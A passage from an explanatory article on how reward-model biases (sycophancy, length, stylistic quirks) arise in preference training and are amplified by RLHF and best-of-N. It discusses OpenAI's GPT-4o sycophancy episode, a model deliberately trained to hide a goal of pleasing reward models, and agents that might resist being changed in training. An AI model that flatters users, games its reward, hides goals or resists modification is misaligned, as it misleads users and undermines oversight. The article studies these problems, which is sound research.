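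Under a weak tilt, $e^{tr}$ is close to $1 + tr$, so the behaviour increases if answers that show it score higher on average. Under a strong tilt, rare answers with very high scores can outweigh the averages. Shapira and colleagues construct an example where this reverses the direction of change.

In one hypothetical case, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of the answers that correct the user score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 compared with 0.15, and a tilt of 1 raises its share of answers from 30% to 37%. At a tilt of 2, the few excellent corrections gain so much probability that agreement falls to 13%. The reverse can also happen when a few agreeing answers score extremely high. An average score gap measured on a benchmark therefore predicts the effect of light optimization better than the effect of heavy optimization.

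Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would keep agreement from rising above its starting rate. It subtracts $\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$ from the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false premise, whenever that number is positive. In the example with a constant gap of 1, the penalty is 1 point. Of all the policies that satisfy the limit, the corrected policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. They didn't test this correction in training. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, but agreement is often implicit, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

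### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has no penalty to set, and the number of answers drawn controls the pressure. Let $U$ be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if it beats the other $N-1$ draws, which happens with probability $U^{N-1}$. Shapira and colleagues show that the behaviour then changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

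The condition has the same form as before, with a power of the answer's rank in place of the exponentiated reward. Because only ranks count, a tiny gap in scores can have a large effect. If 30% of answers agreed with the user and every agreeing answer outscored every correcting one, by however little, best-of-4 would raise the agreement rate to 76%, because it would select a correcting answer only when all four draws were correcting. With 16 draws the rate would be 99.7%. Real scores overlap, so the effect depends on the gap's size relative to the spread of scores within each group. The amount of change can also differ between the two methods. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, a 2025 paper on a smoothed version of the procedure, notes that best-of-N with a fixed N cannot in general be guaranteed to approximate the tilted policy.

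### Does the gap predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first and correct the user. Three open reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters scored all the answers.

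On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the remaining prompts, corrective answers scored higher, so these reward models had no general preference for agreement.

The researchers then tested whether optimization shifted answers in the direction the reward model favored. For each prompt, they drew N answers from a different language model, this time without instructions to agree or correct, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, the share of sycophantic winners rose on prompts where the scores had favored agreement and fell on the others. Some match was expected, because the same reward model supplied both the measured bias and the selection. But the bias was measured on answers that one model was instructed to write,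 and it predicted the outcome for another model's uninstructed answers, so the result does test whether the measurement carries over.

The measured gap may partly reflect style, because an instruction to support the user tends to produce warmer and more assured text, and the study did not control for tone or length. Some prompts also had no factually correct answer. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. All three reward models are small and old by current standards, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for newer ones.

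Shapira and colleagues also found that a public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the best-of-N result, because they had not trained that model against the reward models they measured.

Other comparisons of models before and after preference training have mixed results. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and that most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every pretrained model tested deferred to claims in the prompt, but that the tendency to give up an answer when the user objects arose mainly in later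 training. Both results are consistent with the covariance formula, which allows sycophancy to fall as well as rise. They show that preference training does not always make models more sycophantic, and that much of a model's sycophancy may already be present before preference training begins.

### Length in the policies of 2023

Length is the best-known case of a growing bias. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO on the three datasets described earlier: WebGPT (human labels), Stack (upvotes) and RLCD (model-written answers). Each policy began as a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on example answers. After PPO, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

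Scores also rose. To measure how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO within each bin. An improvement within a bin must come from something other than length. On WebGPT, the score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

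The 2% figure is uncertain because answers from before and after PPO on WebGPT barely overlapped in length, which left few bins with a meaningful comparison. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a penalty three times as strong, which kept the two sets of answers closer together. Features other than length then accounted for 15% of the gain, so length still accounted for most of it.

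The stronger penalty is also a rough test of the theory, since it lowers the tilt from 25 to about 8, which should make answers shorter. On WebGPT, average length fell from 230 tokens to 120. On Stack and RLCD, it hardly changed. The length limit may explain this for Stack, but not for RLCD, where the answers were far shorter.

In another experiment, the researchers discarded the learned reward model and used a formula that depended only on length:

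$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The score is highest when the answer is $L$ tokens long, with $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. OpenAI models prompted to imitate human raters then compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's.

| Dataset | Learned reward: win rate (length) | Length-only reward: win rate (length) | Longest of 8 from the starting model: win rate (length) |
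|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons was about as useful as a formula that counts tokens. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated raters may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, keeping the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than the length-only policy but won much less often. Removing the drift penalty from the length-only training also cut the policy's win rates, to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty blocks repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length with ordinary descriptive text. The result reflects badly on the reward models of the time, though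 they may have learned other useful things that PPO failed to exploit.

In the 2025 reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, length and score were only weakly correlated among answers to the same prompt. Under a weak tilt, the growth in length depends on this correlation, so such reward models should lengthen answers far less than those of 2023 did. A strong tilt could still amplify the remaining length bias.

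### User feedback and the GPT-4o episode

Developers often add several rewards together, and the gap in the combined score is the weighted sum of the separate gaps. In an invented example, a main reward scores agreement with false claims 0.5 points lower, and a second reward, built from user feedback, scores it 1 point higher. If the second reward has a weight of 0.3, the combined gap is −0.2, and a tilt of 5 lowers agreement from 30% to 14%. If its weight is doubled to 0.6, the gap becomes +0.1, and the same tilt raises agreement from 30% to 41%. Changing the weights can therefore reverse a policy's behaviour even when neither reward has changed.

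Something like this may have happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

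OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

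The checks before release had not caught the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but measuring whether users like the answers won't reveal a fault that they like. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the balance between rewards can decide how sycophantic a deployed model is. The episode is also often cited as proof that reward models are sycophantic, but the account contains nothing about whether a reward model had come to rely on a simple feature. OpenAI published no measurement of how either signal scored agreement, and no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data. It did not specify whether the new signal came from a trained reward model. If users did give more thumbs-up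 to agreeable answers, a perfectly accurate model of their ratings would have favoured agreement too, and the fault would lie in the choice of signal. The primary signal, meanwhile, was pushing against agreement.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled version of the same experiment at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained three policies that differed only in the weight of this reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3), with helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per policy, the middle weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the highest by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and the tone became more positive and bubbly. When they optimized the reward too strongly, the policy began ending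 answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which Meta had not trained on this reward, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. That accuracy on ordinary answers gave no protection once a policy was trained to score highly. Users leave hearts on only about one message in a thousand, often when ending a conversation warmly, which may be why the policy learned to say goodbye affectionately.

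From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for the optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward tended to favour answers containing either word over answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

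The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward had never applied. Under the tilted policy, which treats each prompt separately, it would not have spread, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. OpenAI had also reused model-written answers as fine-tuning examples, and many of those in GPT-5.5's training data contained the creatures. A policy's exaggerated habit can thus become part of the next model's starting point, and further optimization can enlarge it again.

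## What does the early-commitment argument claim?

According to the early-commitment argument, reward models' biases come from the order in which a network learns. The parts of the argument come from forum discussions about the goals of AI agents, an introduction to AI alignment, and experiments on reward models. Most of the writers defend only one part, and no single text makes the whole argument about reward models.

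### The premises

Put together, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Simple features of an answer, such as its length, its format or its agreement with the user, predict the preference labels fairly well.
2. Training finds these features before it finds an accurate representation of what people value.
3. Once the simple features explain most of the labels, little gradient remains to replace them. (The gradient is the signal that tells training how to change each of the network's weights.)
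4. The finished reward model therefore scores answers by proxy.

The first premise is partly established. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone trained policies about as well as a learned reward model, so in 2023 length provided much of the useful signal. But single features often predict labels only weakly. In the Skywork data examined by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the presence of a list identified the winning answer only about two thirds of the time, and jargon did little better than chance. The argument is more plausible if several cues act together, and Lamparth and colleagues treat the proxies as correlated, so correcting for one can shift optimization to another.

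Why training should find simple features first is a question for the theory of simplicity bias. The third premise can be checked against the Bradley–Terry loss directly. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and let $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ be the probability that the model gives to the observed label. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -(1-p)$$

A pair pulls on the scores with a strength of 0.5 when the model gives each response an equal chance of being preferred. The pull drops to 0.05 if the model gives the labeled answer a 95% probability, and rises to 0.95 if it gives the wrong answer that probability. Once the model has learned a proxy, pairs that the proxy predicts correctly therefore have less effect on the scores than pairs it gets wrong.

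Suppose a proxy favours the chosen answer in a share $q$ of pairs, and the model has learned to assign probability $q$ to the answer the proxy favours. The average pull is then $2q(1-q)$, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. If some measure of real quality predicts the label equally well whether the proxy is right or wrong, the gradient toward using that measure shrinks to a fraction $4q(1-q)$ of its original size. For a proxy as accurate as lists in the Skywork data, 90% of the gradient remains, compared with 64% at 80% accuracy and 19% at 95% accuracy.

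So a single weak cue leaves most of the pressure to learn quality in place. To remove most of that pressure, the proxies must together predict the labels very well, or mostly favour the same answers as quality does. Such overlap is likely, since knowledgeable answers tend to be longer and more technical. Even then, a small gradient slows learning without stopping it, so the argument also requires that training ends too soon or that the network has by then become worse at learning quality.

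The conclusion is also defensible only as the modest claim that proxy features keep more influence than an accurate model of people's preferences would give them. The newer models that Fein and colleagues tested usually preferred a correct maths solution to an incorrect one of similar length, which a model that looked only at length and tone could hardly do.

### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that reward models "learn shortcuts" may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

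| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models use proxy features | Changing only the feature moves scores more than it moves people's choices | Scores and people's choices move together |
| They learn the proxies first | In copies saved during training, scores respond to length before they respond to correctness | Both responses appear together, or correctness comes first |
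| The proxies persist because the model learned them first | Models with different early training still differ after long training on the same data | They end up alike, whatever came first |

The claim that reward models use proxies is well supported, at least for features such as jargon and vagueness, where the models' preferences differ from those of human raters. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a paper on reducing this reliance, treats the claim as established. But the claim doesn't imply anything about when a model starts using a proxy. A reward model could acquire a length bias in its last hundred steps of training, or inherit one from the pretrained model.

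Evidence that reward models learn crude features first would not show that the order matters. Later training may remove a crude feature, or the feature may persist for reasons unrelated to when it was learned. For example, if raters tend to prefer longer answers, an accurate reward model will keep a length bonus regardless of when it learned to give one.

Testing persistence would require varying the order of the training data. For example, researchers could train one reward model first on pairs in which length strongly predicts the label, and another first on pairs in which length is uninformative. They would then train both on the same large, ordinary dataset until their losses stopped falling. If the first model still gave longer answers a larger bonus than the second did, its early training would have had an effect that the later data could not remove. If both gave the same bonus, the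 ordinary data would explain it, rather than early commitment.

Convexity gives a reason to expect the second result in simple cases. When a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Unless some features are redundant, training that runs to the end reaches the same weights from any starting point. Lasting commitment therefore requires either training that stops early or a network whose features change as it learns. Real reward models may well meet both conditions, but the argument depends on at least one of them.

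*Selective Tie Learning* also describes a result that explains reliance on proxies without referring to the order in which features are learned. For DPO, Moya and colleagues (2026) traced this reliance to two statistics of the preference data: how far the proxy favours the chosen answer on average, and how strongly it correlates with the features that make answers good. They also showed that training on ties, pairs in which neither answer is better, suppresses the reliance overall. If the two statistics determine how much a finished model relies on length, early learning isn't needed to explain it. The effect of ties doesn't settle whether early learning matters, because adding ties also changes which features look useful at the start of training.

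### Where the parts of the argument come from

The idea that training ends in a few simple proxies appears in an August 2022 forum thread about what would go wrong if developers rewarded a powerful agent whenever it made them smile. In a comment there, alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that training favours compact solutions because they leave more parameters free to take any value. Compact solutions therefore fill more of the space of possible networks, and training is more likely to find one. Wentworth guessed that human values themselves come from some tens of simple proxies, and that machine learning would probably produce even fewer. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post written soon afterwards, quotes and disputes his comment.

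The number is a rough guess, not a measurement. The comment also supports less of the early-commitment argument than it seems to, because it is about where training ends and not the order of learning. Wentworth expected the surviving proxies to correlate almost perfectly with reward during training, because otherwise training would have selected something else. On that view, further training should replace a cue as imperfect as length.

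Other participants in the thread did discuss the order in which behaviors are learned. One suggested, with low confidence, that an agent's early heuristics might weaken the gradients that would build a more general method. Another proposed a kind of friction, in which an agent keeps using a habit with a good record and only occasionally tries a new one. A new habit that earns ten times the reward will still win, but one that earns 10% more may get so little use that the old habit keeps growing faster and displaces it.

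This kind of friction depends on the agent learning only from its own actions. A reward model is trained on a fixed set of pairs and receives every label regardless of which features it currently relies on, so it can learn that a better feature works without using it first. Persistence in reward models must therefore come from the shrinking gradient or from changes inside the network, and the thread offers no evidence about either.

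The closest thing to a statement of lock-in is a comment under DavidW's *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (2023). The commenter imagines a model that at first understands its training target only roughly, as "reward over the next hour or so", and later becomes able to define it exactly. If the model's goal is tied to the concept, the goal becomes more precise as the concept does. But if networks have no tidy way to make this link, the model may form a goal around the rough version and keep it permanently. The commenter does not claim to know which kind of network results from training.

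*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the most detailed account of a scorer learning crude cues first. It analyses an imaginary chatbot with three parts. An actor proposes text, a model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic learns to predict a human's reward from the model's internal thoughts. At first the critic might check little more than whether the user is likely to say a word such as "great" or "amazing". With more training it can compute more complex features.

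One such feature is honesty, which the critic could detect by comparing the proposed text with what the model believes. This predicts reward fairly well, because people mark down statements they can tell are false. It fails when people miss a falsehood or wrongly reject a true statement. The critic could instead compare the text with what the model thinks the user believes. That comparison is about as simple and predicts reward better, so training favors it over honesty and may prevent the critic from learning honesty at all.

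This account supports the claim that crude cues are learned early, but it contradicts the claim that they lock in. Each feature is replaced by one that predicts reward better, and the problem arises at the end, when the critic has learned the human's mistakes too accurately, which in reward models would be called label bias. The text also suggests using early learning to instill good values, then ending the critic's training before it comes to value reward itself. Stopping early would be pointless if whatever the critic learned first were certain to persist.

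Its setting also differs from current practice because the imaginary critic starts from scratch, while developers build reward models from networks already trained on much of what people have written. The text acknowledges that language models begin from human reasoning, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice.

### The case against

The strongest opposition comes from Wentworth's essay *Alignment by Default* (2020), written two years before the comment about compact proxies. It argues that pretraining may supply a usable concept of human values before preference training begins. What people write depends on what they want, so representing those wants helps a network predict text. Preference training would then only have to connect the score to that existing concept.

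If so, the second premise is much weaker. Length is obviously simpler than correctness for a network that must learn both from scratch, but a pretrained network may already compute something close to each. It could then rely on the better predictor of the labels from the start.

DavidW makes a related argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goal behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. DavidW argues that this is unlikely if the model understands the intended goal before it starts to pursue goals, because good training performance would then not require a separate proxy. Pretraining makes that order likely. The understanding can be imperfect at first, because when a flawed version of the right concept causes a mistake, a small correction improves performance at once, while a rival concept built from scratch would help only when nearly complete.

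The argument relies on training examples in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. For a reward model, these are the pairs in which the shorter or less flattering answer won. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, these pairs have more influence on training as the model relies more on the proxy. This supports DavidW's view, provided that the data contain enough such pairs and their labels are right.

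Beren Millidge's essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) notes that, in practice, reward models are often much smaller than the policies they train, and their only new part may be a small network or a single linear layer on top of a pretrained model. Such a small addition could hardly learn human values by itself, so if it gives useful scores, the pretrained network must already have contained most of what it needed. Millidge also says that judging an outcome is generally easier than bringing it about, and that text contains a lot of evidence about human values because people discuss them so much.

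These arguments make it hard to believe that reward models miss people's values because the values are too complex to learn in time. They give less reason to think the models will use what they have learned. A commenter under DavidW's post objects that a network can represent the intended goal perfectly in the part that predicts the world and still not use it in the part that approves plans. Similarly, a reward model's last layer may use length even though the layers below it represent the answer as wrong. The last layer's small size does not favour either feature, because a linear layer that can read off correctness can also read off length.

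Pretraining on millions of conversations also lets a network represent both what is true and what a particular person would like to hear. Which of these it learns to use depends on the labels. The commenter who raised lock-in also argues that human raters have predictable blind spots, so a model that fully understands its training might aim for high ratings instead of good answers. Knowing more would then make the model more sycophantic, which is the opposite of what early commitment predicts.

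*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the assumption that training favours compact solutions in Wentworth's sense. A program's description length ignores how much computation it takes to run, whereas a neural network has a fixed number of steps, fixed memory and a vast number of parameters. The post argues that training under those limits may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". This is a good objection to the idea that a few simple rules underlie everything, but it weakens the early-commitment argument less, because that argument only needs some features to be quicker to learn than others. A bundle of heuristics also fits the measured biases rather well. For example, the reward model that favoured triple spaces on political questions and penalised them in work emails was not applying one compact rule.

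### From a biased scorer to a policy's own goals

Some writers treat reward model biases as a small-scale preview of AI systems with the wrong goals. They infer that a reward model that favours agreement produces a policy that agrees, and that this policy has agreement as a goal. The first step is ordinary optimization, but the second needs a further premise about what training puts inside the policy.

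*Reward is not the optimization target* explains why that premise isn't necessarily true. Reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to it, which the essay describes as "chiseling cognition into the agent's network". Its example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts that led to the meal more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts may have been about the friends, not the reward that strengthened them.

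Suppose a policy has learned to write long answers because its reward model gives them higher scores. It may simply have a habit of elaborating, it may aim for thoroughness and misjudge how much detail helps, or it may be trying to get a high score. All three produce the same long answers during training, but policies with these different motives could behave differently when circumstances change. For instance, if the policy learned that short answers now score higher, it would shorten its answers if it sought high scores, but not if it merely had a habit of elaborating. Measuring the reward model's length bias does not show why the policy writes long answers.

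The spread of a behaviour is not enough to show that a model has an aim either. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread beyond the prompts on which it was rewarded, but that is no reason to think the models had any aim concerning goblins.

The premise is easier to accept for the imaginary chatbot with a critic, because the critic remains part of the finished system and chooses among the proposed texts, so a bias in the critic is also a bias in what the system pursues. Language models trained with RLHF usually run without their reward model, unless a developer adds best-of-N selection, so the reward model's biases can usually affect their later behaviour only through the changes training made to the policy's weights.

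A network can have the goal of pleasing reward models and conceal it. Anthropic has released a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers deliberately trained to have this goal, so that others could practise detecting it. The model acted on the goal even in situations unlike its training, and hid it from automated questioning. Simple tests that used only the model's answers also failed to uncover it. Because the researchers trained the goal in deliberately, this example doesn't show how often ordinary training against a biased reward model would produce such a goal.

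An agent with its own goal could also preserve that goal in a way that a reward model can't. If the agent understood that it was in training, it could behave so as to avoid being changed, which is the danger that DavidW's post examines. A reward model only scores pairs that others have chosen, so evidence that its early features persist would be evidence about gradient descent and would not show that agents protect their goals.

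## Why would training pick a simple feature before an accurate one?

Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A feature that the network can already almost compute lowers the loss within a few steps, while one that needs many coordinated changes to the weights helps only later. By then, the simple feature may have removed much of the loss that would have driven the network to learn the complex one. This tendency to rely on simple predictive features is called simplicity bias. Most of the evidence comes from small classifiers and artificial data, where researchers can control how simple and accurate each feature is.

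### Networks with a choice of features

The best-known experiments are in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to determine the label. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

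Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling feature values among the test examples, which broke their link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features at once made no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

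Images gave the same result. The researchers joined a handwritten 0 to each picture of a car and a handwritten 1 to each picture of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the pictures without digits.

In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, and each complex feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on their training examples, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions. This matches what *What do Reward Models Memorize?* found in reward models.

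These results show how extreme simplicity bias can be in data built to reveal it. Preference data is a less extreme case, because single features often predict the labels only weakly.

### How one feature starves another

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The Bradley–Terry loss shows how this works.

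Take preference pairs in which the chosen answer is both longer and more accurate. Let $s$ be the difference in length and $c$ the difference in accuracy, each measured by how strongly it registers inside the network. The model gives these differences the weights $a$ and $b$, so the chosen answer leads by $\Delta = as + bc$. Gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-p)\,s, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = (1-p)\,c, \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta)$$

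Both rates contain the factor $1-p$, which shrinks as the lead grows, regardless of which feature produced the lead. Learning about length therefore also slows learning about accuracy.

If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio $s : c$, and the two features' contributions to the lead stay in the ratio $s^2 : c^2$. Suppose length registers three times as strongly as accuracy. When the lead reaches 4 points, 3.6 come from length and 0.4 from accuracy. The model then predicts the label with 98% confidence, and the pair's pull on the scores has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02. But if two answers are equally long, the model gives the more accurate one only a 60% chance of winning. If the more accurate answer is shorter by the length difference in the training pair, the model gives it a 4% chance.

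*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their weights. Under similar assumptions, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that early in training, a network learns a misleading feature faster than the right one if the misleading feature is common and stronger. Both proofs depend on how strongly a feature affects the network, and a strong feature may not be one a person would call simple.

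Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, measured a related effect in reward models. For the final layer, the size of the update from one pair is exactly

$$(1-p)\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{h}_r \rVert$$

where $\mathbf{h}_c$ and $\mathbf{h}_r$ are the lists of numbers that the network computes for the chosen and rejected answers. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request look very different to the network, so such a pair produces a large update. A working program and a copy with one logical error look almost the same, so that pair produces a small update even when the model ranks it wrongly. Among the categories of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, reasoning pairs were the closest together and produced the smallest updates.

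Xie and colleagues then scaled each pair's loss to cancel the effect of distance. In four training set-ups with base models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 points. But in the hard setting of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, accuracy rose only from 29.5% to 32.5%, still far below chance. Uneven updates therefore help explain why reward models miss subtle errors, but not much of their preference for elaborate answers.

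### Does the accurate feature ever catch up?

In a small demonstration in *Gradient Starvation*, a network that had learned one of two useful features never learned the other, even with longer training or common regularization methods. But no training example there contradicted the first feature, whereas real preference data contain many exceptions to each proxy.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied what happens when a shortcut sometimes fails. They proved that once a network has learned a shortcut that works in a share $\lambda$ of examples, the gradient toward the correct feature shrinks to $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of its original size. The Bradley–Terry loss gives the same factor. They then trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. The correct rule was the product of ten of the inputs, and the shortcut was the product of four others, which usually matched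 the label.

The networks learned the shortcut first, and they took longer to learn the right rule when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable. But the researchers supplied new examples throughout training, and starvation only delayed the right rule, which the networks eventually learned perfectly even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. With a different family of rules, which a network can learn in stages, the networks learned the shortcut and the right rule at the same time. Qiu and colleagues argue that these rules are more like real data, so networks may not always learn the simple feature well before the accurate one.

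The shortcut did not disappear after the networks learned the right rule. If it was right only 60% of the time, its influence faded, but if it was right 90% of the time, most of its weight remained. The loss function explains why. Let the right rule add $\gamma_c$ to the score of the correct label, and let the shortcut add $\gamma_s$ to the score of the label it favours. The average loss is

$$L = -\lambda \log \sigma(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log \sigma(\gamma_c - \gamma_s)$$

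For $\lambda = 0.9$, the value of $\gamma_s$ that minimizes the loss is 2.2 when the model has not learned the right rule at all, and it falls only to about 1.1 as $\gamma_c$ grows large. Some reliance on the shortcut would therefore still lower the loss even if the network had learned the right rule first, so early commitment to the shortcut isn't needed to explain why it lasts.

This calculation assumes the right rule predicts every label. Preference labels contain errors, which limit how confident a well-fitted model can become. If the errors are random, the loss has a definite minimum, where a shortcut that adds no information gets no weight. A length bonus that survives long training on plenty of noisy data therefore suggests length carries information about the labels, perhaps because raters reward it.

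Memorization is an exception, because a network that has memorized its noisy labels again fits all of its data. Such a model can still do badly on new data, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature was always right, another was a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as those of the right feature. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was around one billionth, but the model scored below 40% on test examples where the shortcut was usually wrong.

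The loss of a linear model is convex, so an early choice cannot have trapped the classifier. Puli and colleagues attribute the result to the solution that long training approaches. Once a linear model fits all its examples, further training moves it toward the solution that separates the classes with the smallest weights. A feature with large values needs only a small weight, and the noise features are enough to memorize the examples the shortcut gets wrong, so the model ends up relying on the shortcut regardless of what it learned first.

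The Bradley–Terry loss applies the same logarithmic loss to the difference between two scores, so a reward model that had memorized its training pairs could behave the same way. Its lasting bias would look as if the model had committed to a simple feature early in training, even if the order in which it learned features had no effect.

A different loss can reduce reliance on shortcuts. Puli and colleagues showed this in several image and language tasks, using losses that penalize excessive confidence. *Gradient Starvation* tests a similar remedy, a penalty on large outputs, on Colored MNIST. A network sorts handwritten digits into low and high, and each digit has a colour that usually matches the label. When the researchers reversed the link between colour and label, accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty.

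That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test data. Colour was also both the simpler feature and the better predictor of the training labels, so the ordinary network had not chosen simplicity over accuracy. Colour matched the labels 80% to 90% of the time, while the shape of the digit could predict only 75% of them because a quarter were deliberately wrong.

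### Simplicity as a cost in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network should prefer a simple rule to a more accurate one. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of examples that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever information is needed to correct its mistakes. A complex rule takes more bits to describe but leaves less to correct. The theory predicts that training arrives at the rule with the smallest total,

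$$L(p) + N\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)\big]$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $p$, and $N$ is the number of labels. The expectation is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule's probabilities $p_x$ differ from the true ones, $p^*_x$. Only the second term grows with the number of labels.

The following example uses invented numbers. A rule that favours the longer answer is right about 60% of preference pairs, and a richer rule that judges quality is right about 75%. If a rule is right in a share $q$ of pairs and states that probability, each label costs

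$$-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. That is 0.971 bits for the length rule and 0.811 for the quality rule, a saving of 0.16 bits per pair. If the quality rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the cheaper choice only beyond about 31,300 pairs.

The table adds a third rule, which also predicts some of the raters' mistakes. It is right 77% of the time and takes another 10,000 bits to describe. The totals leave out the bits needed to describe the length rule, which all three would share.

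| Rule | Extra bits to describe | Total for 10,000 pairs | Total for 100,000 pairs | Total for 1,000,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (60% right) | 0 | **9,700** | 97,100 | 971,000 |
| Quality (75% right) | 5,000 | 13,100 | **86,100** | 816,000 |
| Quality and rater mistakes (77% right) | 15,000 | 22,800 | 92,800 | **793,000** |

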